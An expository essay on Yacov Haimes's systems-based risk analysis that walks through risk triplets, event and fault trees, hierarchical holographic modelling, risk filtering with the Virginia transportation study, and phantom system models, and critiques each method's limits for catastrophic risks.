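# Systems-based risk analysis and its use for catastrophic technological risks

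## What systems-based risk analysis is

Systems-based risk analysis is a way of studying hazards that comes from systems engineering, which deals with large installations and networks such as dams, water supplies and power grids. A system is a set of parts that work together for some purpose. The analyst studies how the parts depend on one another and lists the ways the whole could fail, before estimating how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Yacov Haimes and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed the methods now known by that name.

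Haimes wrote on water resources in the 1970s and spent 1977–78 as a congressional science fellow, according to his obituary in HSToday, a homeland security news site. In 1987 he came to the University of Virginia and founded its Center for Risk Management of Engineering Systems. According to UVA Engineering, the university's engineering school, he supervised 40 doctoral students there and wrote a textbook that had reached its fourth edition when he retired in 2019. The agencies whose risks the centre studied included the FBI, NASA and the Virginia Department of Transportation.

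Haimes (2008), *Systems-based risk analysis*, addresses "the complex problem of coping with catastrophic risks" from an engineer's standpoint. It is the seventh chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), who loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a worldwide scale. They count an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people, even if some region escapes it, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000, and they leave the range between the two figures vague. Existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently ruin its prospects, are the most severe kind. Haimes's worked examples are much smaller, and involve a solvent in groundwater, a hospital in a hurricane, a levee, and a highway bridge. He refers to terrorism and national infrastructure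 but works through no case in which the damage is worldwide, so it remains open whether his methods suit risks on that scale.

### Six questions

The whole approach hangs on six questions.

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. What would the consequences be?
4. What could we do about it?
5. What would each option cost, counting benefits lost and new risks as well as money?
6. How would a decision taken now change the options open later?

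The first three make up risk assessment and come from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two consulting engineers. In 1991, Haimes added the other three, which make up risk management.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turned their questions into a definition. A risk scenario is a course of events by which a system departs from its intended working and causes harm. To each scenario sᵢ the analyst attaches a probability pᵢ and a consequence xᵢ, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

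R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The formula's inventors deliberately left out multiplication. They thought the common phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they proposed "probability and consequence" instead. Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst at Stanford, still cites their definition when she explains what a quantitative analysis has to compute.

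"Probability" here means a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, and they calibrate probability with a lottery. To give an event a probability of 0.632 is to be as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An event that has never happened can therefore have a probability, although there may not be good grounds for a particular figure.

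### A pump and its backup

Engineers commonly use diagrams called event trees and fault trees to work out scenarios and their probabilities. An event tree starts with an initial event and traces its possible outcomes, while a fault tree starts with a failure and traces its possible causes.

For example, a chemical tank might have a cooling pump and a backup that should start if the main pump stops. In this example, with invented figures, the main pump stops in one year out of ten, the backup fails to start one time in twenty, and when both are out the operators shut the plant down in time four times out of five. The event tree then has three branches that end in a loss.

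| Course of events | Probability in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump stops, backup starts | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | $10,000 |
| Both pumps out, operators shut down in time | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.004 | $200,000 |
| Both pumps out, operators too late, tank bursts | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 | $20 million |

Each row is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. Adding the probabilities from the bottom row upward gives the exceedance probability, the probability that the loss is larger than a given amount. It is 0.001 for a loss above $1 million, 0.005 for a loss above $100,000, and 0.1 for any loss at all. Kaplan and Garrick plot these points, smooth them, and call the result the risk curve.

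The fault tree for the same plant starts with "no cooling water" at the top. This happens only if both pumps are out, so the two causes meet at an AND gate and their probabilities multiply. The backup pump fails if its switch jams (0.02) or its motor seizes (0.03), so these faults meet at an OR gate. Adding their probabilities is accurate enough when the numbers are this small, and gives 0.05 for the backup. Multiplying by the other pump's 0.1 gives 0.005 for the loss of cooling, which matches the sum of the last two rows of the table. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does this sort of calculation for an entire plant. Kaplan and Garrick considered the best-known risk curves to be those of the Reactor Safety Study, an American government report on nuclear power stations.

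The multiplication at the AND gate is valid only if the two pumps fail independently. Suppose both draw their power from one cable, which fails in one year out of a hundred. The probability of losing cooling then rises from 0.005 to about 0.015, and the chance of a burst tank triples with it, even if the outage doesn't slow the operators' response. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single fault a common-cause failure. An analyst who examined each pump carefully but ignored the wiring would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

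A missing cable is one example of a more general objection to risk analysis. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it, critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that the possible scenarios are infinite and any analysis is finite, so the real worry is the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and give two replies. The first is that the alternatives to building a reactor also have incomplete lists of scenarios, so incompleteness alone does not count against reactors. That is fair, but the lists need not be equally incomplete, because a technology with a century of accidents behind it has fewer surprises left than one with none. The second reply is to add a category called "other" to the set of scenarios and estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence. Part of that evidence is that no scenario in this category has happened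 yet.

But a triplet needs a consequence as well as a probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could assign one to a scenario that has no description. This may not matter much for the chemical tank, since there is a rough limit to the damage a tank can do. The limit is far higher for a hazard to the whole world, and the "other" category could hold most of the risk. A record free of disasters is also weaker evidence of safety for such a hazard. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that nobody could have observed a past in which our species had died out, so our survival does not show that such disasters are rare.

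Suppose the owner of the plant wants to reduce the risk. He could lay a second cable, buy a third pump or drill the operators, and he would compare these options by their cost and by how far they lower the curve. Haimes holds that the sixth question matters more than this comparison. He argues that a decision cannot count as optimal "in any sense of the word" unless the manager has assessed, as far as possible, how it affects later options. The third pump may be the cheapest way to cut this year's risk. But if it takes the only space where a cooling system that needs no power could later be installed, the owner will be worse off over the decade, and a comparison of only this year's costs and risks would not show that. Haimes's standard seems right to me, but it is also the most demanding part of the scheme, because it requires a forecast of how the system will change under each choice.

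### Systems and their states

Forecasting a system requires describing its condition. Haimes does this with state variables, which are quantities that describe the system at a given time. A farmer deciding when to irrigate looks at soil moisture, and a physician looks at temperature and blood pressure. In Haimes's example of a hospital in a hurricane, the state variables are the working condition of the electric power, water supply, telecommunications and intensive care unit. Each of these four parts is a subsystem, meaning that it is itself a system with its own states. The water supply, for instance, has mains, a distribution network and pumps.

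In Haimes's usage, the hospital's vulnerability consists of those of its states that could let a storm or an attacker do harm. It is therefore a vector, or list of quantities, and he warns that reducing it to one score could hide the causes of the risk. The 0.05 probability for the backup pump also depends on the system's state, because it varies with how recently somebody tested the motor. A manager who cancels the tests to save money changes that probability, even though the system diagram stays the same. In *Systems-Based Guiding Principles for Risk Modeling, Planning, Assessment, Management, and Communication*, Haimes (2012) sets out ten principles for the field. One is the central role of state variables, and another is that a complex system needs several models because no single model captures every aspect of it.

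Systems are interdependent when they rely on each other to work, as when a power station burns gas from a pipeline whose compressors run on electricity. In *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008) distinguish several forms of coupling: flows of energy or material, flows of data and control signals, and economic links between regions or industries. One of their cases involves several of these. In June 1999 the Olympic Pipeline in Washington State ruptured and leaked 277,000 gallons of gasoline. Citing the federal accident investigators, Haimes and his colleagues attribute the rupture to a computerised control system that responded slowly or not at all. The pipeline stayed shut for more than a year, trucks and barges took over the deliveries, and retail prices rose. Tracing this accident from cause to consequences therefore means studying the control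 system and the fuel market as well as the pipe and the company that ran it.

### Four methods and a test

In *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, a talk at a conference on systemic risk, Haimes (2006) presented four methods in turn, and they can be used in sequence. With hierarchical holographic modelling (HHM), analysts decompose a system in several overlapping ways and list what could fail under each. This may produce hundreds of scenarios, but the later steps cannot restore any that HHM missed. Analysts then use risk filtering, ranking and management (RFRM) to cut the list to a few scenarios and weigh responses to them. The partitioned multiobjective risk method (PMRM) measures the losses, with a separate average for the extreme range because one average over all outcomes can hide a rare disaster. The inoperability input-output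 model (IIM) traces how lost production in one industry reduces production in others. The order can vary. Since lost production is itself a loss, an analyst might well run the IIM before the PMRM and use its results there.

Each method has its own needs.

| Method | What the analyst must have | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| HHM | People who know the system from different sides | Between them they can imagine the failures that matter |
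| RFRM | Judgements of likelihood and consequence for each scenario | A scenario that ranks low is safe to set aside |
| PMRM | A probability distribution of losses, including its extreme end | The distribution fits where data are thinnest |
| IIM | Records of what industries buy from one another | Each industry's purchases stay in proportion to its output |

A method can be applied to a new kind of hazard if analysts can obtain its inputs for that hazard and its assumptions still hold. Success on earlier problems is not enough to show this, because those problems may have had inputs that were easier to obtain or assumptions that were easier to meet. The three case studies in Haimes's talk were an electromagnetic pulse attack on the United States, a raised terrorism alert, and the bridges and tunnels of Virginia. All three concern rare and extreme events, but Haimes describes their effects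 as financial, "as opposed to life or death".

Global hazards differ widely in how well their probability can be estimated. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that craters and telescope surveys supply enough data to constrain the probability of an asteroid impact fairly tightly, but they know of no rigorous way to assign a probability to a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that direct data on extreme events are almost always lacking, and describe a statistical method for using indirect data instead. Bostrom and Cirkovic call it "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that can be analyzed with rigorous methods, because many of the largest risks would then go unexamined.

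Haimes recommends that managers revise their models and decisions as results come in. This is sound advice for a water company, which can apply what it learns from one leak to later ones. But the approach can fail even where data are plentiful, because it requires someone to survive each mistake and learn from it. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that with an existential risk, the first mistake leaves no opportunity to learn.

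## Finding what can go wrong by decomposing a system several ways

Hierarchical holographic modelling (HHM) supplies the list of scenarios that the other methods work on. Haimes published it in 1981, and in his 2006 talk he describes it as a way to capture a system's risks across its "multiple aspects, perspectives, and hierarchies". The model is hierarchical because the analyst breaks each part of the system into smaller parts, and holographic because it shows the same system from several sides, as a hologram does. Analysts draw it as a diagram of labelled boxes, which they fill in from site visits, interviews and records of past incidents.

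### From viewpoints to scenarios

*A Risk Assessment Methodology for Critical Transportation Infrastructure* (Haimes, Lambert and colleagues, 2002), a study for the Virginia Department of Transportation, gives a full example. A steering committee picked five sites around the harbour of Hampton Roads: a traffic management centre, a bridge, a bridge-tunnel and two interchanges. The details were sensitive, so the published study uses a general road system instead.

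Analysts start by choosing viewpoints, which Haimes calls head-topics. The Virginia team chose eight and divided them into 35 subtopics, some of which they divided again.

| Head-topic | Subtopics |
|---|---|
| Willful (deliberate attack) | Cyber attack; physical attack |
| Natural | Seasonal weather; extreme events such as hurricanes and earthquakes |
| Structural | Technology; design; material; maintenance |
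| Environmental | Hazardous materials; pollution; alterations to the environment |
| Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA): computers that monitor and run equipment from a distance | Hardware; software; control system; modelling; feedback; equipment |
| Interdependency | Power; communication; supplies; water; finance; emergency response; government operations; the military; people |
| Organizational | Leadership; management; communication; employees; policies |
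| Usage | Capacity; flow; signs and signals; restrictions |

A subtopic is still too broad for an analyst to assign it a likelihood or a consequence. Physical attack divides into bombing, arson, biological or chemical attack, nuclear or radiological attack, and hostage-taking, and "bombing" alone covers anything from a wrecked interchange to a broken signpost. The team therefore split bombing into four scenarios. A large bomb on a road structure would kill people and close the route for a medium to long time. A large bomb among the traffic could also set off secondary blasts and cut power and communications. A large bomb at a roadside building would close the road for a shorter time, and a small bomb at a sign or a light would do little more than slow the traffic. Each scenario is specific enough to become one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

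The list grows quickly at this level of detail. If the other four kinds of physical attack also gave four scenarios each, one subtopic out of 35 would have produced 20 scenarios. At that rate, a large system soon yields the hundreds of scenarios that Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert set out to filter in *Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling* (2002).

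The Virginia team asked what can go wrong in two ways. "How can the system fail?" leads to storms and worn-out bridges, while "How can one make the system fail?" leads to attacks. Stan Kaplan, who worked on the study, had recommended the second wording in a lecture published as Kaplan (1997), *The Words of Risk Analysis*. He took it from a Russian theory of invention. Working out how to wreck a bridge is a design problem, so an engineer can use the same techniques that inventors use. The results can be very specific. For example, an HHM that Haimes showed for the 2006 inauguration of Virginia's governor in historic Colonial Williamsburg includes a gunman among the parade's participants and period costume as an attacker's cover. Even so, Kaplan thought the search for scenarios was "part science and a large part art", and the people who fill in an HHM's boxes still have to supply most of the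 art themselves.

### Why a single breakdown hides risks

A single hierarchy puts each item under one heading, so it separates items that are related in other ways. Haimes (2017), in *Understanding, Modeling, and Managing Interdependent Complex Systems of Systems*, gives the example of a company that makes two products in three plants. The company can divide its business by plant and then by product, or by product and then by plant. Both diagrams end in the same six boxes, such as "product A at plant 2", but group them differently. In the plant-first diagram, a fire that stops both products at plant 2 falls within one branch, while a design flaw that spoils product A at every plant is spread across three.

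The scattering can also distort the probability estimates. An analyst who goes plant by plant may multiply the three plants' chances of spoiling product A as if they were independent, which is the same mistake as ignoring the cable that feeds both cooling pumps. The product-first diagram makes this mistake harder to make because it has a box for everything product A needs no matter which plant makes it.

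Haimes's main illustration is the basin of the Maumee River in the American Midwest. Its planners could divide it into five planning areas made up of counties, eight watersheds, seven objectives such as protecting fish and wildlife, or three planning periods. In his diagrams, one county contains three watersheds, and one watershed crosses three counties. Suppose that fertilizer from farms in one county kills fish two counties downstream. A county-by-county analysis would list farms working normally upstream and a dead fishery with no local cause downstream, but both fall in one box in the watershed diagram. The county diagram is the better guide when a county dismisses its water inspectors, because that endangers three watersheds at once. Haimes calls switching between arrangements "flipping" and regards it as a key feature of the method.

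Organizations can hide risks in the same way. *A Holistic Management Framework for Software Acquisition* (Haimes, Schooff and Chittister, 1997) models the US Department of Defense's software purchases from six viewpoints. Users state what they need, a purchasing authority writes this into a contract, and a contractor builds the system. Users and contractors generally communicate through the purchaser. If the purchaser mistranslates a need that the user stated properly, and the contractor meets the contract, neither the user nor the contractor has reason to report a fault. A diagram of the stages of the purchase, with a box for turning needs into requirements, shows the analyst where to look for such an error. The viewpoints can take different mathematical forms. Haimes, Schooff and Chittister suggest fault trees for reliability, network diagrams for the schedule and probability distributions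 for the cost.

### The diagram as a picture of success

More viewpoints give more scenarios, but showing that the boxes cover everything takes a separate argument. The conference chapter *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001) offers one. It relies on the success scenario, S₀, in which everything goes as planned. Kaplan pictures S₀ as a path through the system's possible states. A risk scenario leaves that path at an initiating event and continues to its own end state.

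On the chapter's account, an HHM diagram depicts S₀. Each box stands for actions or results that success requires, and therefore also for the set of scenarios in which at least one of them fails to occur. The union of all these sets is then a complete set of risk scenarios. The reasoning is elementary logic. If success requires conditions A₁ to Aₙ, then

success = A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ

failure = not A₁, or not A₂, or … or not Aₙ

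Every failure must therefore fall into at least one box, provided that the n conditions are everything success requires.

A failure may also fall into several categories, because the method doesn't require them to be mutually exclusive. In one of the Virginia scenarios, the bombing of a power facility puts out the traffic signals. The team filed it under interdependency, but it would fit just as well under deliberate attack, or under usage, which includes signals as a subtopic. This overlap is useful when people are looking for scenarios, because it gives them three chances to think of this one. But it leads to double counting when they add up probabilities. If two categories have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, and a scenario with a probability of 0.01 lies in both, the chance of a failure is 0.04, not 0.05. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve is a running sum of such probabilities, so the analyst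 has to remove the duplicates before drawing it.

The Virginia diagram only partly fits this account. "Signs and signals" names something that has to work, but the analyst must first restate "Bombing" as the condition that no bomb goes off. The list of such negative conditions has no natural end, because the road must also be free of everything else that could close it, including things nobody has thought of. Haimes and colleagues describe the eight head-topics as "not complete" but adequate to start from, and warn that an HHM is "never finished".

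Even where the fit is good, this completeness does not ensure that the analyst has identified the specific ways the system can fail. In the chemical tank example, failure of the common cable falls under both "main pump runs" and "backup starts". The set of scenarios is therefore formally complete even if the analyst has never looked at the wiring, because each box stands for a set of failures without listing them. A diagram with a single box labelled "the plant works" would also give a complete set, but it would be useless. The description of success can also be too narrow. If the owner defines success as a cool tank, coolant that seeps into a river does not count as a failure. A search for failed boxes will also miss accidents in which every part works as specified.

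Having several ways to find scenarios also created a problem for the definition of risk. By 1997 Kaplan was adding a small c, for "complete", to the set of triplets to show that it should include all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". But HHM, fault trees and other techniques can produce different lists of scenarios for the same plant, so if the list is part of the definition, the plant's risk depends on the technique used. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick therefore removed the list from the definition in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001). They based risk on a "true" set of scenarios that belongs to the problem itself, and treated any list an analyst makes as an approximation of that set.

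The new definition is an improvement, since two teams with different lists now disagree about one risk instead of describing two. But it doesn't provide a way to measure how far a list is from the true set, which nobody can inspect because it includes scenarios that people don't yet know enough to describe. Derbyshire (2026) makes the related point in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that a risk analysis can use only the relevant knowledge that exists at the time.

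Kaplan and colleagues thought the differences between lists a little awkward in theory but "not a problem practically". Whether they are a problem depends on why the lists differ. If one team writes "bombing" where another writes "car bomb" and "parcel bomb", the difference is harmless because both have covered the same risks. But if one team has thought only of bombs and the other only of floods, each will leave its client unprepared for a risk the other identified.

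Engineers who design burial sites for nuclear waste face the same difficulty, and their safety assessments may have to look a million years ahead. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) reviewed 14 such assessments in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*. They distinguish completeness (covering everything relevant) from comprehensiveness (covering enough to reach a firm judgement about safety). They write that identifying every relevant factor is extremely ambitious and, by some accounts, unachievable. They also found no agreed meaning for comprehensiveness in choosing scenarios.

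Tosoni and colleagues suggest covering every scenario in which the site breaches one of its performance targets. In their example, the clay around a waste canister must stay between −4 and 100 °C and keep a density between 1,800 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre. Analysts can start from each limit and work back to whatever might breach it. This gives engineers a measurable definition of "success", which an HHM box often does not. The method works because people already know a good deal about how clay, heat and water interact, and analysts could not use it on a system without established limits. Tosoni and colleagues also concede that some important factors may remain "unknown unknowns", which are very unlikely to enter the list at any stage.

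### Four teams and one kind of control system

If nobody can inspect the true set of risks, the next best evidence comes from comparing lists that different people have made for the same system. HHM suits this kind of comparison. Haimes, Lambert and colleagues had already used it during the purchase of a large database to look for gaps in the analysts' and managers' understanding of the risks (*Hierarchical holographic modeling for risk identification in complex systems*).

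A bigger comparison took place at a workshop on SCADA systems on 2 June 2005. According to Haimes, about 60 experts worked in four teams, and each team made its own HHM. A red team played attackers and hackers, and a blue team represented the owners and operators of the systems. A vendor team represented the companies that develop and sell the systems, and a policy team represented the government and industry associations. Separate teams were a sensible precaution because many methods of collecting ideas in workshops tend to favour consensus over diversity, as Tosoni and colleagues note.

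The four teams' subtopics overlapped by less than 10%. The merged diagram includes entries as different as searching a company's rubbish, exploiting its emergency response plan, the weak incentive for vendors to provide security, and the lack of actuarial data on past attacks. Haimes concludes that the result reinforces the value of bringing many viewpoints to the search. The small overlap supports this conclusion, since leaving out any one team would probably have lost most of its entries.

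But the four teams' lists overlap so little that a fifth team might also find mostly new problems. The merged list could therefore contain only a small fraction of what can go wrong.

Biologists have a method for this sort of question, called capture-recapture, which they use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries tags, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same sum works for lists. Haimes's talk does not give the number of items on each list, so the figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose that teams A and B list 50 items each and have 5 in common. A tenth of B's items are on A's list, so A's 50 items should be about a tenth of the total:

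N = (50 × 50) / 5 = 500

Between them the teams have found 95 different items, and about 405 would still be missing.

The calculation is valid only if team B is as likely to list an item that A has found as one that A has missed. Haimes's organizers formed the teams around different viewpoints, so this assumption is a poor one. Suppose the system has only 95 weaknesses. The attackers can see 50 of them and the operators can see 50, with 5 visible to both, and each team lists everything it can see. The overlap is again 5 and the calculation again gives 500, although the teams have together listed all 95.

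The estimate can also be too low. A system might have 1,000 weaknesses, of which 100 are conspicuous. If each team finds a random half of the conspicuous ones and none of the rest, the teams will list 50 items each, with about 25 in common. The calculation then gives a total of 100, when more than 900 weaknesses remain undiscovered.

Both cases follow from one formula. Let pᵢ be the chance that team A lists item i and qᵢ the chance that team B does. If the teams do not confer and there are many items, the sum comes to roughly

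N × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + c)

Here p̄ and q̄ are the averages of these chances over all N items, and c is their covariance, which measures whether the two teams tend to see the same things. The estimate is too high if c is negative, as when one team sees mostly what the other misses, and too low if c is positive, as when both see the same conspicuous items. There were reasons to expect both effects at the workshop, and the overlap alone doesn't show which was larger. An overlap under 10% is therefore compatible with a list that is nearly complete or one that is missing most items.

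The organizers would have learned more by dividing the 60 experts at random into mixed teams, each with some attackers, operators, vendors and officials. Two such teams would have about the same chance of listing any given item, so c could not be negative, and the sum would give a rough lower limit on the number of weaknesses. Mixed teams might well find fewer items, since attackers who sit among officials may think less like attackers. The organizers could run both kinds of team, using the original kind to produce a long list and the mixed kind to estimate how many weaknesses it misses.

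The overlap also depends on who decides whether two entries are the same. In the merged diagram, "authentication" appears in three places, while "cascading effects" and "interdependency with external infrastructures" are separate entries but may describe one problem. A stricter rule for matching entries lowers the overlap. A count of subtopics also doesn't measure their importance. The four teams may have agreed on the worst danger while differing about hundreds of small ones, or they may all have missed that danger.

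### Linking subsystems through the states they share

An HHM lists the parts of a system and their failures, but it does not describe how a change in one part alters another. Some relations also form loops, which a hierarchy cannot represent. In the burial site that Tosoni and colleagues use as an example, groundwater changes the water content of the clay, which changes the clay's swelling pressure. The pressure changes how easily water passes through the clay, and this alters the flow of groundwater again. Tosoni and colleagues therefore draw the relations as a network.

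Haimes designed phantom system models to represent connections between subsystems. He presented them in *Phantom System Models for Emergent Multiscale Systems* (Haimes, 2007), which grew out of conversations with a colleague about "emergent and unprecedented" systems of systems. The parts of a system of systems are themselves systems, often with different owners and purposes. In *Modeling complex systems of systems with Phantom System Models* (Haimes, 2012), he worked through a prototype and explained that the method draws on HHM and on the state variables that subsystems share.

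The strict definition of a state matters here. Haimes defines the states of a system, given a model of it, as the smallest set of independent variables with a certain property. Their values at one moment, together with the known inputs, decisions and random and outside influences, determine every variable in the system from then on. If two subsystems have a state in common, anything that changes it can disturb both. A simplified pair of subsystems shows how. Let x₁ stand for the states that belong only to subsystem 1, x₂ for those that belong only to subsystem 2, and z for those they share. Then

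next x₁ = f₁(x₁, z)

next x₂ = f₂(x₂, z)

next z = g(x₁, x₂, z)

Because x₂ does not appear in the first line, subsystem 2 can affect subsystem 1 only through z. An analyst studying how trouble could spread between them can focus on z and ignore most of the internal detail of both.

In a case study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Haimes applied the idea to the communication, navigation and surveillance subsystems of air traffic. The analysts listed the states of the whole system and marked which subsystems each belonged to. In the existing arrangement, 8 of the 19 states, including the accuracy of the GPS signal, belong to more than one subsystem, compared with 10 of 16 in a newer arrangement they also examined. The signals for high-frequency radio and satellite communication each belong to one subsystem in the existing arrangement and two in the newer one. The two lists differ,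 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the subsystems are more closely connected in the newer arrangement.

The analysts made similar tables for decisions, decision makers and resources. In the existing arrangement, all three subsystems depend on satellites. In a fault tree for the newer arrangement, failure of flight management control appears twice, as a main branch and, further down, as one cause of a broken data link. An analyst who treated these as independent failures would make the same mistake as with the two pumps. *Regional Infrastructures as Complex Systems of Systems* applies the same approach to regional infrastructure, using fault trees that rank risks without data on component reliability, which are scarce. Analysts must still know which parts depend on which.

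Engineers already understand the radios, satellites and aircraft used in air traffic, but the way they combine them is new. Phantom system models add something useful to HHM here, because finding the new connections with a table of shared states takes little work. Many systems that people call unprecedented are probably, at least in part, new combinations of familiar components.

A system with unfamiliar parts is much harder to decompose. Phantom system models draw on system identification, in which engineers infer the inner workings of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Haimes's definition can be used to test for a missing state. If a system starts twice from the same values of all its listed states, receives the same inputs, and then behaves differently by more than chance allows, the list is incomplete. But this test requires repeated runs. Before an unprecedented system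 first runs, its designers can only guess at its states from systems that seem similar, and if they overlook one, they will also overlook the failures that spread through it.

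## Cutting hundreds of scenarios to a few

Risk filtering, ranking and management (RFRM) is an eight-phase procedure that cuts the scenarios from an HHM to a number that an organization can study closely. *Assessing and Managing Risks to Information Assurance* (Lamm, 2001), a master's thesis that Haimes supervised, gives the final number as 10 to 20.

| Phase | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| I. Scenario identification | Knowledge of the system, literature, past incidents | An HHM and its list of scenarios |
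| II. Filtering by decision-maker | The decision-maker's scope, time horizon and level | The scenarios that concern that person |
| III. First severity matrix | Likelihood and consequence, judged in words | The scenarios that rank as severe |
| IV. Evaluation on eleven criteria | Ratings of high, medium or low | A profile of the system's weak defences |
| V. Second severity matrix | Numerical probabilities from records or experts | A ranked short list |
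| VI. Risk management | Costs, policies and engineering information | Options and their trade-offs |
| VII. Safeguarding against missing critical items | The chosen options and the dropped scenarios | Revised options |
| VIII. Operational feedback | Experience of using the method | Better filters and an updated HHM |

In their original paper on the method, Haimes and colleagues call filtering "a precursor to, rather than a substitute for" considering all the scenarios together. But managers will probably see only the short list, so it matters a great deal which scenarios the filters remove.

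### Whose risks count

Phase II removes scenarios outside one decision-maker's interests and responsibilities. In the Virginia road study, Haimes and colleagues sorted decisions into three levels. Officials such as the state's Secretary of Transportation make strategic decisions, which cover terrorism, environmental damage and dependence on other systems. District administrators make operational decisions, such as how to allocate resources, and local staff make tactical decisions about daily maintenance and snow removal. For the strategic level, the analysts looked for scenarios with a high social impact, high damage costs, and a need for several agencies to respond together. This removed most organizational scenarios but kept those about leadership, management and long-term maintenance.

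The filter is a reasonable way to divide work, since the Secretary can't oversee routine tasks such as scheduling snowploughs. But it sorts some scenarios by who normally handles the cause, and a minor cause can have a major effect. For example, bridge inspections are handled locally, but skipping one can lead to a collapse. Careless staff and poor communication also make many other scenarios more likely, yet the filter removes them from the list given to the people who could reform the whole department.

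A risk can also fall outside everyone's remit. Suppose that a long power cut would cost twenty agencies $10 million each, and that each agency gives strategic attention only to losses above $25 million. All twenty would correctly apply their own rules and drop a scenario that costs $200 million in total. The Virginia criteria partly guard against this because they count damage to other agencies as well as to the department, but no phase of RFRM compares different decision-makers' lists to find scenarios that none of them kept. A state government could make that comparison for its own agencies, but no decision-maker has a remit that covers the whole world.

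### Five scenarios from Virginia

In phase III, analysts place each remaining scenario in a grid called a risk matrix. The Virginia version has five columns for likelihood, from "unlikely" to "frequent", and five rows for effect, from "loss of life" to "no effect". Each cell has a severity of low, moderate, high or extremely high. The analysts placed five scenarios in the matrix and set the threshold below "high", to keep only those rated high or extremely high.

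| Scenario | Likelihood | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large car bomb | Unlikely | Loss of life | Kept |
| Road accidents in heavy rain | Occasional | Loss of life | Kept |
| Major rail accident near an interstate | Unlikely | Loss of life | Kept |
| Minor accident to a vehicle with hazardous cargo, no spill | Seldom | Partial inoperability | Dropped |
| Bombing of a power facility, which puts out traffic signals | Unlikely | Partial failure | Dropped |

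The bombing of the power facility scored low because the analysts counted only its effect on traffic signals. Such a bomb could also shut down water pumps and hospital equipment and kill the facility's staff. Counting a single death would have moved the scenario to the top row, into the same cell as the car bomb, and the analysts would have kept it, even though the attack and its likelihood had not changed. The consequence in a risk triplet therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

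A transport department can reasonably limit its analysis to the roads, as long as somebody else studies the blackout. But "low risk" here means low risk to traffic, and a reader who sees only the label could easily take it to mean low risk to Virginia.

The study contains a safeguard against this mistake. Haimes and colleagues list four scales of consequence: safety and health, the working of the system itself, the working of interdependent systems, and the environment. The worst level on the scale for interdependent systems is complete and long-term inoperability. A destroyed power facility would presumably score near it, but the example's matrix has no rows for this scale. Analysts could fill in one matrix for each scale and keep any scenario that ranks as severe on at least one of them, although more scenarios would then remain.

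### Eleven criteria and a second look

In Phase IV, analysts examine how each remaining scenario could overcome the system's defences, using eleven criteria grouped under three properties. Redundancy is the ability of spare components to replace failed ones, resilience is the ability to recover after a failure, and robustness is insensitivity to outside stress. The last three columns give the Virginia ratings.

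| Property | Criterion | Meaning of a high rating | Car bomb | Rain | Rail accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Undetectability | Nobody is likely to notice the first events before harm occurs | High | Low | High |
| Redundancy | Uncontrollability | Nobody can easily act to prevent the harm | High | High | Medium |
| Redundancy | Multiple paths to failure | The harm can come about in several ways, some perhaps unknown | High | Low | High |
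| Resilience | Irreversibility | The system cannot return to its earlier condition | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Resilience | Duration of effects | The harm lasts a long time | High | Medium | High |
| Resilience | Cascading effects | The harm spreads to other systems | High | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | Operating environment | The scenario results from outside stress | High | High | High |
| Robustness | Wear and tear | The scenario results from use | Not applicable | Medium | Low |
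| Robustness | Interfaces | The outcome depends on links among hardware, software, people and organizations | High | Not applicable | High |
| Robustness | Complexity and emergent behaviour | The whole may act in ways that its parts do not reveal | High | Low | High |
| Robustness | Design immaturity | The design is new or unproven | Medium | Low | Low |

The car bomb rates high on eight criteria, the rail accident on six and the rain on two. The Virginia analysts dropped no scenarios at this phase and used the ratings to see where defences needed work. Some of the ratings are limited in scope. The car bomb rates only medium for irreversibility because crews can rebuild the property, and the analysts note that this does not account for deaths.

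The bombing of the power facility would probably have rated high for cascading effects, but phase III had already removed it. Analysts who checked for cascading effects before using the matrix would have been more likely to keep it.

Phase VI compares the cost of each option with the damage it prevents. In phase VII, the analysts test these options against the scenarios that the filters removed, because each option changes the system and could make a dropped scenario important. For example, one of the Virginia options extends a traffic information programme so that it also monitors critical structures. If the monitoring runs on mains power, an attacker could disable it by bombing the power facility first, so a scenario that once mattered only for traffic signals would now matter for the defence against bombs.

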